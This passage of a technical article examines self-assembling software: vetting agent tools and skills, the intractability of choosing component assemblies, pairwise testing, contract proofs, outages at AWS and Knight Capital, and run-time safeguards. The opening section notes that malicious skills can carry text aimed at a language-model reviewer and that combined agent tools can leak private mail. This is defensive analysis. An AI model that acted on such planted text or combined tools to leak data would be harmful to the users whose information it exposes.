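The number of public tools and skills counted as dangerous depends partly on whether the count includes vulnerable skills or only malicious ones. A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, such as a script that runs text from a web page as a command, while a malicious skill is intended to do harm. An automatic scanner can confuse the two, and it can also flag harmless code, such as a backup tool that reads many files and sends them to another machine. A scan may therefore flag many skills of which only a few are malicious, and confirming those takes closer inspection, preferably by running them in isolation. The result also depends on which skills are scanned, because a marketplace may hold thousands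 that hardly anyone has installed.

### Signatures, pinned versions, permissions and review

Several established defences for software packages also apply to tools and skills. A digital signature lets the agent's operator verify who published a part and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not protect against a careless or dishonest publisher.

Pinning a version means the operator approves one exact copy and refuses later ones until someone has approved them too. Without pinning, a publisher can offer a harmless tool, wait until people rely on it and then change the code or the description. Pinning also delays security repairs, so somebody has to keep reviewing new versions. It works best for code that runs on the operator's own machine. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the operator can pin the description and refuse to continue when it changes, but the server's owner can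 still replace the code.

Permissions limit the damage a harmful part can do if it passes the other checks. A tool that converts currencies doesn't need access to the user's files, so the operator can deny it that access. The limits have to cover combinations of tools as well as single ones. An agent with one tool that reads private mail and another that publishes web pages can leak the mail, although neither tool could do so alone. Asking the user to approve each risky action helps if the requests are rare and clear enough that people read them.

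Review before publication can catch mistakes and deliberate attacks. For a skill, reviewers have to examine the written instructions as carefully as the scripts, and check whether either fetches more material from the internet later. If either does, the reviewer has approved only part of what the agent will follow. A language model can review far more skills than people can, but a malicious skill may contain text meant to influence that model too. An operator can avoid some of these problems by allowing only a short list of reviewed and pinned parts, but then the agent can't find a new tool when it needs one.

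## Why not every assembly can be checked in advance

A program with twenty interfaces and three interchangeable components for each has 3²⁰ possible assemblies, or about 3.5 billion. Running each one for 10 seconds, the trial period REX uses for the web server, would take about 1,100 years. A fourth component for just one of the interfaces would add 1.2 billion assemblies and another 370 years.

The number of switches grows even faster. A controller can go from any assembly to any other, so *n* assemblies allow *n* × (*n* − 1) ordered switches. The web server's 42 assemblies allow 1,722, and a seventh cache would add 534. The program with twenty interfaces has about 12 billion billion switches. Testing each switch once would still not be enough, because a swap at a different moment may leave the program in a different hybrid state.

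### What separate tests leave out

The program with twenty interfaces has only 60 variants to test if components are tested one at a time. But this misses faults that appear only when particular components work together.

The web server could easily acquire such a fault. Porter and colleagues mention that the HTTP handler that both caches and compresses adds ".gz" to a file's name before looking for the compressed copy in the cache. Suppose a programmer adds a cache that discards pages after a minute to keep them fresh, but keeps any file whose name ends in ".gz" because the programmer assumes it is an archive that never changes. This works well with the handler that only caches. But the handler that also compresses stores every page under a name ending in ".gz", so visitors may get an old version for days. Each component does what its programmer intended and could pass its own tests.

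*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "interaction failures" for faults that appear only when certain conditions combine. They note that components which have run for months without trouble may suddenly fail when use of a program jumps, because new customers and new machines bring untried combinations. In a self-assembling system, this can happen without new customers, because the controller produces new combinations as part of its normal work.

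### Creation and adaptation as mathematical problems

A clever algorithm might find good assemblies without trying them all. Wareham and de Haan (2022), in *Viable Algorithmic Options for Creating and Adapting Emergent Software Systems*, examined how far this is possible. They modelled components and interfaces on those of Dana, and wrote the requirements as a list of inputs, each with the output the program must give. An assembly is valid if its interfaces fit together, and working if it also gives the right output for every input on the list. They then defined two problems:

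- **Creation.** Given the requirements, the pool, the main component and a reward function, find the working assembly with the best reward, or report that none exists.
- **Adaptation.** Given all this and an assembly that already works, find the working assembly with the best reward.

A small example with ten components and five requirements allows 68 valid assemblies, of which only 8 work. REX would treat all 68 as correct.

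Even the eight assemblies that work do not all behave the same way. One of their components is called only for a kind of input that the requirements don't cover, so any of four variants of that component can be used. For one such input, four of the eight assemblies return 1 and the other four return 2. Checking the assemblies against the requirements cannot reveal this difference.

### Why no algorithm can handle every pool

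Wareham and de Haan prove that no algorithm can solve either problem for every possible pool, even with unlimited time and memory. Their proof for creation needs only one component. Take any program M and an input x, and write a component that first runs M on x and then returns 1. Let the only requirement be that the result is 1. The single possible assembly works if M eventually stops, and fails if M runs forever. An algorithm that always solved the creation problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. (The proof that no tool can approve every safe hot swap has the same basis.)

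The argument for adaptation is slightly longer because the system already has a working assembly. Suppose this assembly has three components and only returns 1. A two-component assembly can also be built from the pool, and one of its components runs M on x before returning 1. If the reward favours programs with fewer components, the shorter assembly is the right choice exactly when M halts on x. Again, an algorithm that always chose correctly would solve the halting problem.

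These proofs use only a few components and interfaces, so keeping the pool small does not avoid the problem, which comes from what a single component's code may do.

### Programs that are quick to check

Both problems remain intractable even when every program must finish quickly. Wareham and de Haan require each assembly to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square. Each assembly is then quick to check against the requirements, but there are too many assemblies to check them all.

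The proof relies on a puzzle called dominating set. Imagine a map of towns and a budget for *k* fire stations. Every town must have a station or border on a town that has one. No known algorithm solves this quickly for all maps, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. (If one did, then P would equal NP, and thousands of other hard problems would have quick solutions too.)

Wareham and de Haan turn the map into software by giving the main component *k* required interfaces, one for each station. Every interface has one variant per town, and choosing a variant means placing that station in that town. Each town also has one requirement. The requirement's input marks that town and its neighbours as "true", and the program must return 1, which it does only if one of the marked towns has a station. An assembly therefore meets all the requirements exactly when its stations cover the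 map.

Suppose two stations must cover five towns, A to E, along one road. Each station can go in any town, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 assemblies. Stations in B and D cover every town, as do stations in B and E or in A and D. The two stations can be swapped in each pair, so 6 of the 25 assemblies work. Anyone can find these by trial. With 100 towns and ten stations, there are 100¹⁰ assemblies, or a hundred billion billion, and an algorithm that always found a working one quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

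Accepting imperfect answers does not help in general either. Under similarly accepted conjectures, Wareham and de Haan rule out fast algorithms that fail on only a small number of inputs, and fast randomized algorithms that are right at least two-thirds of the time. They also rule out fast algorithms that guarantee a result within a fixed multiple of the fewest possible components or the shortest possible code.

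### Which limits help

A problem can be hard in general but manageable when certain numbers are small. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable for a number *k* if some algorithm solves it in at most *f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ steps, where *n* is the size of the input, *c* is a constant, and *f* can be any function of *k*, even one that grows very fast.

Suppose a program may contain at most eleven components, including the main one, and each interface has at most two variants. Building a program then takes at most ten choices between two components, which gives at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assemblies. This limit holds even if the pool contains thousands of components for other purposes. If each interface had 1,000 variants, the same ten choices would give 10³⁰ assemblies, and doubling the number of variants would multiply that by 1,024.

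Wareham and de Haan worked out which limits are enough. The table gives the numbers for creation. Some are slightly higher for adaptation. "Levels" is the number of components in the longest chain from the main component down.

| Limits | Result | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 variants per interface, 1 interface provided per component, 3 levels | Hard | Interfaces that one component requires |
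| 2 variants per interface, 1 interface provided and 2 required per component | Hard | Levels |
| 3 components in the pool, 2 variants per interface, 2 levels | Hard | Interfaces, since one component may provide many |
| Few interfaces, few components per program, 1 interface provided per component, 2 levels | Hard | Variants per interface |
| Few variants per interface, few components per program | Tractable | The pool |
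| Few variants per interface, few interfaces required per component, few levels | Tractable | The pool |
| Few interfaces and few components in the pool | Tractable | The code and the list of requirements |

For creation, every limit in the last three rows is necessary. There is no guarantee if programs can grow to any size, even with only two variants per interface, or if the number of variants is unlimited, even when programs are small.

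The results also weaken an argument for emergent software. The Lancaster group suggests that using small components that each do one job helps limit the number of combinations. Wareham and de Haan call this explanation incomplete, because their hard cases are built from such components too. Something else must explain why the web server is manageable, most likely its small size.

### What the theorems do not show

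All these results concern the worst case. They rule out algorithms that would succeed on every pool, including pools designed to encode a puzzle. Real pools may be much easier. The general algorithm behind the last three rows of the table allows for up to (*v* + 1) to the power *r*ᵈ assemblies, where *v* is the largest number of variants per interface, *r* the largest number of interfaces a component requires, and *d* the number of levels. For the part of the web server that varies, these are 6, 2 and 4, which gives 7¹⁶, or about 33 trillion, while the actual number of assemblies is 42. Wareham and de Haan call this algorithm's running times "ludicrously" long, but expect that better algorithms could follow.

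They also reject the conclusion that emergent software is impossible, and describe their results as interim guidelines. Existing systems show that the task is sometimes feasible, but the conditions that make it feasible remain an open question. The researchers want an answer because if nobody knows why a method works on today's systems, nobody can predict when a larger system will make it slow or unreliable.

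Wareham and de Haan find circumstantial evidence that adaptation is easier than creation. They proved creation hard for every reward function, but proved adaptation hard for only two, the number of components and the length of the code. Further proofs could remove that difference. A better reason to think adaptation is easier is that REX keeps its complete list of assemblies after the initial search. If the list is short, REX can find a better assembly by going through it. But if another widely held conjecture is true, no preparation of manageable length makes every later adaptation quick. The proof uses a reward function that Wareham and de Haan admit is artificial.

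A system that cannot find the best assembly can keep the one it has and lose only speed, but adopting an assembly that wrongly appears to work could do much more harm. The theorems assume that a short list of inputs and outputs is enough to determine whether an assembly works. This makes checking easier in their model than in practice, because it leaves out faults that depend on timing, on several threads running at once, or on a swap in the middle of a task.

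### Testing every pair

Engineers who cannot test every combination can still test every pair of variants. Take a program with four interfaces and three variants for each, which gives 81 assemblies. The nine assemblies below are enough:

| Test | Cache | Compressor | Scheduler | Logger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
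| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs of numbers appears in exactly one row. Cache 2 and logger 3, for example, appear together in test 4. No smaller set of tests could cover every pair, because the caches and compressors alone form nine pairs and each test includes only one of them. This kind of table is called a covering array.

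The savings grow with the size of the program. According to *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter on the method, as few as 45 tests can cover every pair among twenty factors with five values each. The same 45 tests would be more than enough for twenty interfaces with three variants each. At 10 seconds per test, they would take seven and a half minutes instead of 1,100 years.

The method assumes that every failure can be triggered by combining just two particular variants. The nine tests above cover only a third of the possible combinations of three variants. If the program failed only with cache 1, compressor 1 and scheduler 2, all nine tests would pass.

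Evidence from real failures partly supports this assumption. Kuhn and colleagues report that in one NASA application, a single value triggered 67 per cent of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93 per cent, and up to three for 98 per cent. Across the kinds of software NIST studied, no failure needed more than four to six values. But the researchers warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs or more, which makes it insufficient for critical software. Testing all combinations of four to six values would catch far more, and newer algorithms have made such tests practical to generate, but the tests require many more runs.

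These percentages may also be too optimistic for emergent software. They come from ordinary programs, which don't search automatically for fast configurations. A controller runs its chosen assembly for hours at a time, so a fault that occurs in only one combination of three variants could affect most users if that combination is also fast.

A covering array also selects assemblies without specifying how to test them. It would include an assembly that combines the cache that keeps ".gz" files with the handler that compresses, but the fault would appear only if the test changed a page, waited more than a minute and requested the page again. The array doesn't cover switches between assemblies either.

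### Proving components separately

Another reply is to prove components correct instead of testing combinations of them. Each function in an interface gets a contract, which states what must be true before a call and what the function guarantees afterwards. A contract for opening a file could guarantee that the file is empty, which would exclude a component that adds data after the old contents. A contract for sorting could guarantee that the result contains the same items as the input, in sorted order.

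An engineer then proves that each component satisfies the contracts of the interfaces it provides, assuming only that the components it uses satisfy theirs. If these proofs succeed, any variant can replace any other without a new proof. The number of proofs therefore grows with the number of components rather than the number of assemblies. The program with twenty interfaces would need 60 such proofs, plus one that the contracts together ensure the whole program does what it should.

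Recent work shows that this kind of reasoning can cover even an unlimited number of systems. In *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2026) study control software of the kind railways use. Engineers write general procedures once, and each installation has its own objects and connections between them. A scheduler runs the processes in fixed phases without letting them interrupt one another. The aim is to prove a safety property for every installation that obeys certain rules, so that engineers only have to check that a new installation obeys them.

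Their method has three main steps:

1. A tool derives a contract for each piece of process code and has Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software, confirm that the code keeps it.
2. An engineer supplies an invariant, a statement that should remain true throughout the run, whatever the number of objects.
3. Dafny checks that the invariant holds at the start, that every step permitted by the contracts preserves it, and that it implies the safety property.

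The proof reasons about an arbitrary object, much as we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without checking every pair. Cimatti and colleagues applied the method to industrial models with tens of thousands of lines of code and generated contracts. Dafny proved all the generated contracts automatically, and the researchers established several safety properties for all permitted configurations.

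This is consistent with the theorems of Wareham and de Haan. The engineers designed the railway software so that every permitted configuration would be correct, and wrote the invariant that shows why, rather than asking an algorithm to pick the correct assemblies out of an arbitrary pool. The method gives no answer when no suitable invariant is found.

The results do not apply directly to emergent software. The configurations in this work differ in their objects and connections, not in which implementation of an interface they use, and each stays fixed throughout a run. A hot swap would need a separate proof that the new component can take over the old one's data at the moment of the swap.

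Contract-based verification also depends on the contracts covering everything that matters. If a contract states only that a cache returns what the server last stored, the cache that keeps ".gz" files too long would satisfy it. Two components could each satisfy their contracts but together use up the machine's memory if no contract limits memory use. A component that a language model or an evolutionary search has just written comes without a proof, so someone or something would have to produce one before the controller could use the component.

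Other researchers are trying to keep such proofs up to date as systems change. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes how to turn structured requirements for robots into statements that verification tools can check, and the results into evidence for a safety argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking evidence from design, operation and later changes. Its software rewrites the safety argument whenever a specification or verification result changes, which saves clerical work and prevents people from using an old argument after its evidence is gone. So far, only the design stage has been implemented. Both approaches verify models of the software, so they assume that the running program matches its model.

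*QFabric* (2026) describes a system for a circuit board that runs both Linux and an operating system for tasks with strict deadlines. When a task breaks its timing contract, the system checks whether the task's state and effects allow a move to the other operating system, and whether that operating system has time for it. After the move, it checks again and decides whether to keep the change. This avoids having to test every move in advance, but the last check happens after the task has already moved.

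### Restricting the pool

The simplest response is to allow fewer assemblies. If only five of the twenty interfaces have three variants and the rest have one, there are 3⁵ = 243 assemblies. Running each for 10 seconds takes about 40 minutes. But there are 58,806 possible switches between them, and testing each switch even once for 10 seconds would take almost a week. Engineers could restrict the system further by approving only eight assemblies, which allows just 56 switches. They would also have to check any intermediate assemblies that REX passes through during a switch.

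This reply works only if people can tell in advance which variants will be worth keeping. The Lancaster group reports that this is hard, and much of the case for emergent software depends on that difficulty. In the web server, an engineer might well have removed the plain handler as too primitive, yet it was the fastest choice for some mixed traffic. Engineers would know more if they waited to remove variants until after trials, but the assemblies must already be safe to run in those trials.

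A restricted pool also has to stay restricted, because each new component requires more checking. Suppose a programmer adds a fourth cache to the program with 81 assemblies. Testing everything would require tests of 27 more assemblies and 5,076 more switches. Testing every pair would require three more assemblies, each combining the new cache with a different variant of every other interface. With contracts, the new cache would need one more proof, as long as the existing contract still contains everything that other components rely on.

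## How automatic reconfiguration fails in practice

Self-assembling software has had few opportunities to cause a public accident. The published systems are small. The 2016 prototype that Porter and Rodrigues Filho describe had a little over 3,000 lines of code, including the web server. Its failures, such as slow trials and a controller that kept alternating between two web servers, affected only the researchers' own requests.

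The closest evidence comes from large commercial systems that change their own structure according to rules engineers wrote. These systems do not learn which structure is best, so their accidents mostly show what can go wrong when software replaces parts and coordinates changes.

### How Amazon's database lost its addresses

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted customers for about fourteen and a half hours. It began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. These details come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

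Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines behind the name change often, as some fail and others join, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic and the share each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently at separate sites so that updates can continue if one fails.

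Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one applied before. The failure then developed as follows:

1. One Enactor passed this check and began to apply its plan, but unusual delays forced it to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
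5. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan there with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. Every address for the regional service disappeared.
7. The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a later plan. People had to repair it by hand.

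Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order. Deleting old plans and running three Enactors are both sensible. Tests of a single Enactor would have missed the fault because it required two Enactors and an unusual delay. Repeating the check at the moment of each update could have stopped the old plan, and a clean-up that skipped any plan in use could have kept the addresses in place.

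If several controllers could change the same program, one might remove a component that another had just selected. REX avoids this race because it has one controller for one program. The risk is greater when software is assembled across many machines, because engineers then have good reasons to run more than one copy of the controller.

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the outage to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25, but other services remained impaired until the following afternoon.

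### Overload that outlasts its cause

One of these services was EC2, which rents out virtual machines. Its management software holds a lease on every physical server and must renew each lease through a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all. There were so many servers that attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue.

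AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". The original cause was gone, but the software made no progress, and the engineers had no established procedure for recovery. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the software had renewed every lease.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and feedback inside the system keeps it there after the shock ends. AWS does not use the term in its account, but the collapse fits the description.

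The standard example is a retry storm. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step and resend any request that goes unanswered for four steps. During a surge, requests wait longer and clients start sending copies. If 40 requests are overdue, clients add about ten copies per step, which keeps the total at about 40, above the server's capacity, even after new requests fall back to 30. The server then wastes capacity on copies of requests it has already answered. The simulated server recovered from a short surge, but after a longer one its backlog grew without limit.

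Such failures seem to be uncommon but serious. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls them rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for them. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), they studied 22 cases at 11 organisations and attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to this cause. Large, visible failures are more likely to be reported publicly, so these numbers don't show how common metastable failures are among all software faults.

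Bronson and colleagues consider metastable failures much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about distributed systems, welcomed their paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineering, health care and operations research have long dealt with similar problems. Some prediction is possible, though. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulators and imitation services to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable. Emergent software would make this harder, because each assembly has its own capacity and a surge that one survives may overwhelm another.

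A learning controller could also become part of the feedback loop. Suppose a surge in traffic slows a web server, and the controller responds by trying other assemblies. If it tries one without a cache and then switches back, the cache starts empty. The server has to read more files from disk, which slows it further and can prompt the controller to experiment again. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes a similar loop in a 2022 outage at Slack. With less data in the cache, more requests reached the database, which became too overloaded to refill the cache.

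Restarting machines or turning customers away can end a retry storm, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that these measures leave the cause in place. In their example, two remedies change the order of work without adding capacity: clients could wait longer after every failed attempt, or the server could answer original requests before retries.

### Controllers that undo each other's work

Amazon's outage also included oscillation, in which a system keeps switching back and forth. A health-checking service removes faulty machines from use and restores them when they pass a later check. During the recovery, it put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed a check, left service, passed the next check and returned. This switching increased the load on the checking service and delayed it, and the delays caused another automatic system to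 take whole groups of machines out of use. The connection errors ended after engineers switched off that second system at 9:36 a.m.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues analyse a similar incident at an unnamed commercial gaming platform. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of machines active. Every active machine sent it regular signals called heartbeats. When a machine's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that machine to sleep and woke an idle one.

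After several machines crashed, the others took over their work and became so busy that they missed heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Waking a machine took longer than putting one to sleep, so the number of active machines fell before the replacements arrived. The replacements then had too much work and missed heartbeats themselves. The cycle continued even after the crashed machines had recovered.

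Farahbakhsh and colleagues call the underlying weakness a metastable fault, in which each component acts to restore stability but disturbs another in the process. They propose delaying every sleep command by more than the time a machine needs to wake plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10, an overloaded machine would stay active for more than 70 seconds, long enough for another machine to wake.

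They prove that this ends the oscillation in a simplified model, which assumes that overload stops as soon as enough machines are active and that all crashed machines eventually recover. The waking time must also be measured correctly, and a delay chosen for one kind of machine could be too short for another.

Some feedback loops are even harder to foresee. In another case described by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, an air-conditioning failure made a machine overheat, and a temperature controller put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. An engineer who looked only at the software would have missed the connection, because it depended on the temperature of the room.

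Emergent systems could develop such loops between two learning controllers. Suppose one controls how a load balancer divides requests and the other chooses a web server's assembly. When the server is slow, the first controller sends it fewer requests. The second then finds an assembly that works well under light traffic, so the first sends heavy traffic again. Each controller changes the conditions under which the other learns. A single controller can already face a smaller version of this self-referential problem. A shared reward would give both controllers the same goal, but they could still react to each other's changes too early or too late.

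### Knight Capital and the return to old code

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its trading software, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings about the events, and agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

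The software received customers' orders and divided each into smaller orders to send to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

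In July 2012, Knight prepared to join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker in an order) that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old function on all eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and no one did.

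Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending small orders. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's software registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the program still sending orders.

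Knight's staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Orders with the flag kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight is a better example of why returning to an earlier version may fail than of a program reconfiguring itself badly, because people caused the original error. The old code had been harmless for years because no order carried the flag, but orders under the new trading programme did. A controller that returns to an assembly it used last month also relies on its inputs still meaning what they did then. If a new component elsewhere has changed the data's format or meaning, the formerly reliable assembly may be dangerous.

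### Misbehaviour without a faulty part

In 2006, the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul used the term "emergent misbehaviour" for unwanted behaviour of a whole system that people cannot easily predict from its components. The gaming platform's oscillation fits this description well. It depended on how long the cluster manager and the machines took to act, so reading the code of either revealed no obvious cause.

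In *More Is Different*, Russo (2026) argues that when many AI agents write and change software together, each agent may complete its own task correctly while the software as a whole becomes more tangled and fragile. The usual response of checking each contribution more carefully would then miss the problem.

Russo presents no new measurements, and the studies he cites support a weaker conclusion than his. He cites failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent for systems of several cooperating agents. He reports that agents resolved 65 per cent of separate programming problems in one test but only 21 per cent in another, where tasks depended on earlier ones. Russo attributes the drop to interactions, but a chain of dependent tasks is harder even for a single agent. He also cites a survey in which software delivery became 7.2 per cent less stable while the use of AI tools rose by 25 per cent,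 but this does not establish that the tools caused the instability.

Russo offers seven conjectures, each with conditions that would refute it. One is that reliability will drop abruptly somewhere between one and three agents per human engineer, because people will no longer have time to review the changes properly. Another is that failures will spread more often when the agents' code is more densely connected. Russo states that the "empirical status remains open" for all seven, so they are useful as a research programme but not yet as a basis for setting staffing levels.

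Applying the argument to emergent software requires further caution because Russo's agents interpret instructions in ordinary language, while REX components have formal interfaces. Russo notes that a broken agreement is easier to identify between services that communicate through formal interfaces. Such interfaces remove some misunderstandings between components but do not prevent faults of timing and order. Amazon's Enactors used formal database transactions, which kept each update consistent, but the combination of valid updates and a valid clean-up still erased the addresses.

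Russo also defines comprehension debt as code that passes automated checks although no engineer on the team can reliably reproduce the reasoning behind it. The idea applies to an assembly that a controller selected by trial, even when people wrote and understood all its components.

### What people can still explain

Porter and Rodrigues Filho accepted in 2016 that people would no longer understand exactly how a self-assembling system works. In return, they expected software that responds to its surroundings, "including the completely unexpected". They did not regard the loss of understanding as total, because they hoped unexpectedly good assemblies would teach programmers something about design.

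When the automatic response fails, people have to step in. Amazon's Enactors could not repair the missing plan, and the EC2 software could not clear its queue. Engineers had to work out the state of both before they could act, while customers were already losing service. Their task would have been harder if a controller had also been changing the software while they investigated.

Engineers can also fail to understand conventional software. People wrote the Planner, the Enactors and the clean-up, yet nobody noticed the race between them until it caused an outage. A small emergent system may be easier to investigate than a conventional one with millions of lines of code, as long as engineers can find out which assembly was running and keep it from changing while they examine it.

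The learning method in REX helps with part of this. Porter and colleagues estimate how much individual components affect the reward, so an engineer can look up whether the controller currently favours a cache or a compressor, and by how much. A complex neural network would not make this so easy to see. But the estimates describe past rewards, so they explain much less than an account of how the program works would. They could show that a cache had been slow, but not that its hash table was the cause.

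Engineers can explain a particular choice only if the log also records the random draw that Thompson sampling made at the time. They can then recalculate the choice exactly from the estimates and the draw. Otherwise, they may see only that the controller picked an apparently inferior assembly for ten seconds.

In the fault described earlier, one cache keeps compressed pages for days because it misclassifies them as archives. Visitors complain that they received old pages on Tuesday. From the log of which assemblies ran that day, the engineer finds that all the complaints came while this cache was running with the handler that compresses pages. That narrows the search from more than 30 components to two. The engineer can then rebuild the assembly and repeat the requests, if someone recorded them.

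The mistake would not show in the logged rewards, because they measure only speed. To discover it, the engineer has to compare a page with its original and read the code of both components.

If a swap in the middle of a task causes an error by leaving the program in a hybrid state, rebuilding the new assembly from the start may not reproduce the error. Reproducing it would require a log of when each swap happened, which calls were in progress and what data passed to the new component. Keeping such a log for every request would slow the server and could store private information.

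Engineers also cannot establish cause from a log alone. If errors began at 10:05, just after a switch, the new assembly may be responsible, or a change in traffic may have caused both the errors and the switch. Engineers could distinguish these explanations by running the old and new assemblies on the same recorded requests. For a failure involving several machines, they would need the machines' clocks to match closely, because a difference of a fraction of a second could reverse the apparent order of events in the logs.

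Even a complete record helps only if people can use it in time. A controller that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, more than anyone will read without a tool to pick out the unusual ones. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's failure, its software sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

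## Keeping a changing system within limits, and getting it approved

Engineers who cannot test every assembly in advance can still limit what a running system does. The table compares four safeguards that work at different times, each of which depends on something it cannot check.

| Safeguard | What it checks | What it can stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural rules | The parts and connections in a requested assembly | A forbidden assembly, before it starts | Rules that cover the danger, and components that match their descriptions |
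| Run-time verification | A mathematical model, updated with measurements | A change that would break a requirement, according to the model | The model, the measurements and the requirements |
| Simplex design | The output of an untrusted part, or the state it would lead to | A bad output, before it takes effect | A correct check and a simple, reliable backup |
| Gradual release | Results for a small share of users | The spread of a fault to everyone else | Measurements that reveal the fault, and an old version that still works |

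### Rules on which assemblies may run

A structural rule is a condition on the parts of an assembly and the connections between them. In REX, the controller requests an assembly using a string that lists both, so a small program could check the string against the rules before the system loads anything.

For example, one cache keeps any file ending in ".gz" too long when it works with the handler that both caches and compresses. Adding this cache to the web server's original pool gives 48 assemblies, four of which use it with that handler. A rule against the combination removes the fault and leaves 44 assemblies. Applying the rule takes almost no work, but nobody could write it before discovering the problem.

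The strictest approach is to list every permitted assembly. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) describes a method of this kind by Morin and colleagues, in which engineers define a set of configurations beforehand and the software picks the most suitable one as it runs. A looser rule might require every connection to a patient database to go through the component that checks passwords. This rule would also cover components that did not exist when the engineer wrote it, as long as they declare all their connections, but a component that secretly opened its own connection would pass the check.

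The checking program also has to examine any assemblies that REX passes through during a switch. Even then, it cannot measure how well a permitted assembly works once it is running.

### Rechecking requirements while the system runs

Run-time quantitative verification uses recent measurements to calculate whether a system still meets its requirements. Calinescu and colleagues describe what engineers have to prove as

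S, D ⊨ R

If the software follows its specification S and the assumptions D about its surroundings are true, the requirements R hold. Engineers usually try to show this before release. But D includes facts that can change later, such as how often an outside service fails.

Their example is a system that helps patients at home. An analysis service examines a patient's data, and in 12 per cent of cases the result leads the system to call an alarm service. The patient can also request an alarm directly. Let *x* be the share of calls on which the alarm service fails, and *y* the same share for the analysis service. The probability that a call to the analysis service leads to a failed alarm is

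P = (1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x*

and one requirement limits it to 0.005. With *x* = 0.04 and *y* = 0.0015, P is about 0.0048, which is just low enough. If the alarm service starts to fail on 4.2 per cent of calls, P rises to about 0.00503 and the system no longer meets the requirement.

A monitoring component records the failures and updates *x* and *y* by Bayesian learning. If P becomes too high, the system looks for another alarm service that brings P back under the limit. The system can do this before any patient is affected in the way the requirement describes. Failures of alarms that patients requested themselves also raise the estimate of *x*, so the system can predict that automatic alarms have become too unreliable.

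Deriving such a formula can take a long time for a large system, but engineers need to do it only once, and putting new values into it takes almost no time. Another method reuses the results for parts of the model that have not changed, which made verification up to 100 times faster.

### Two assemblies and a required success probability

A fuller example is the currency trading system in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017), which must complete at least 90 per cent of its runs successfully. In a simplified version, a market watch service reads exchange rates, and an analysis service decides whether to trade. If it decides against trading, the system returns to the market watch. Otherwise an order service makes the trade and a notification service confirms it.

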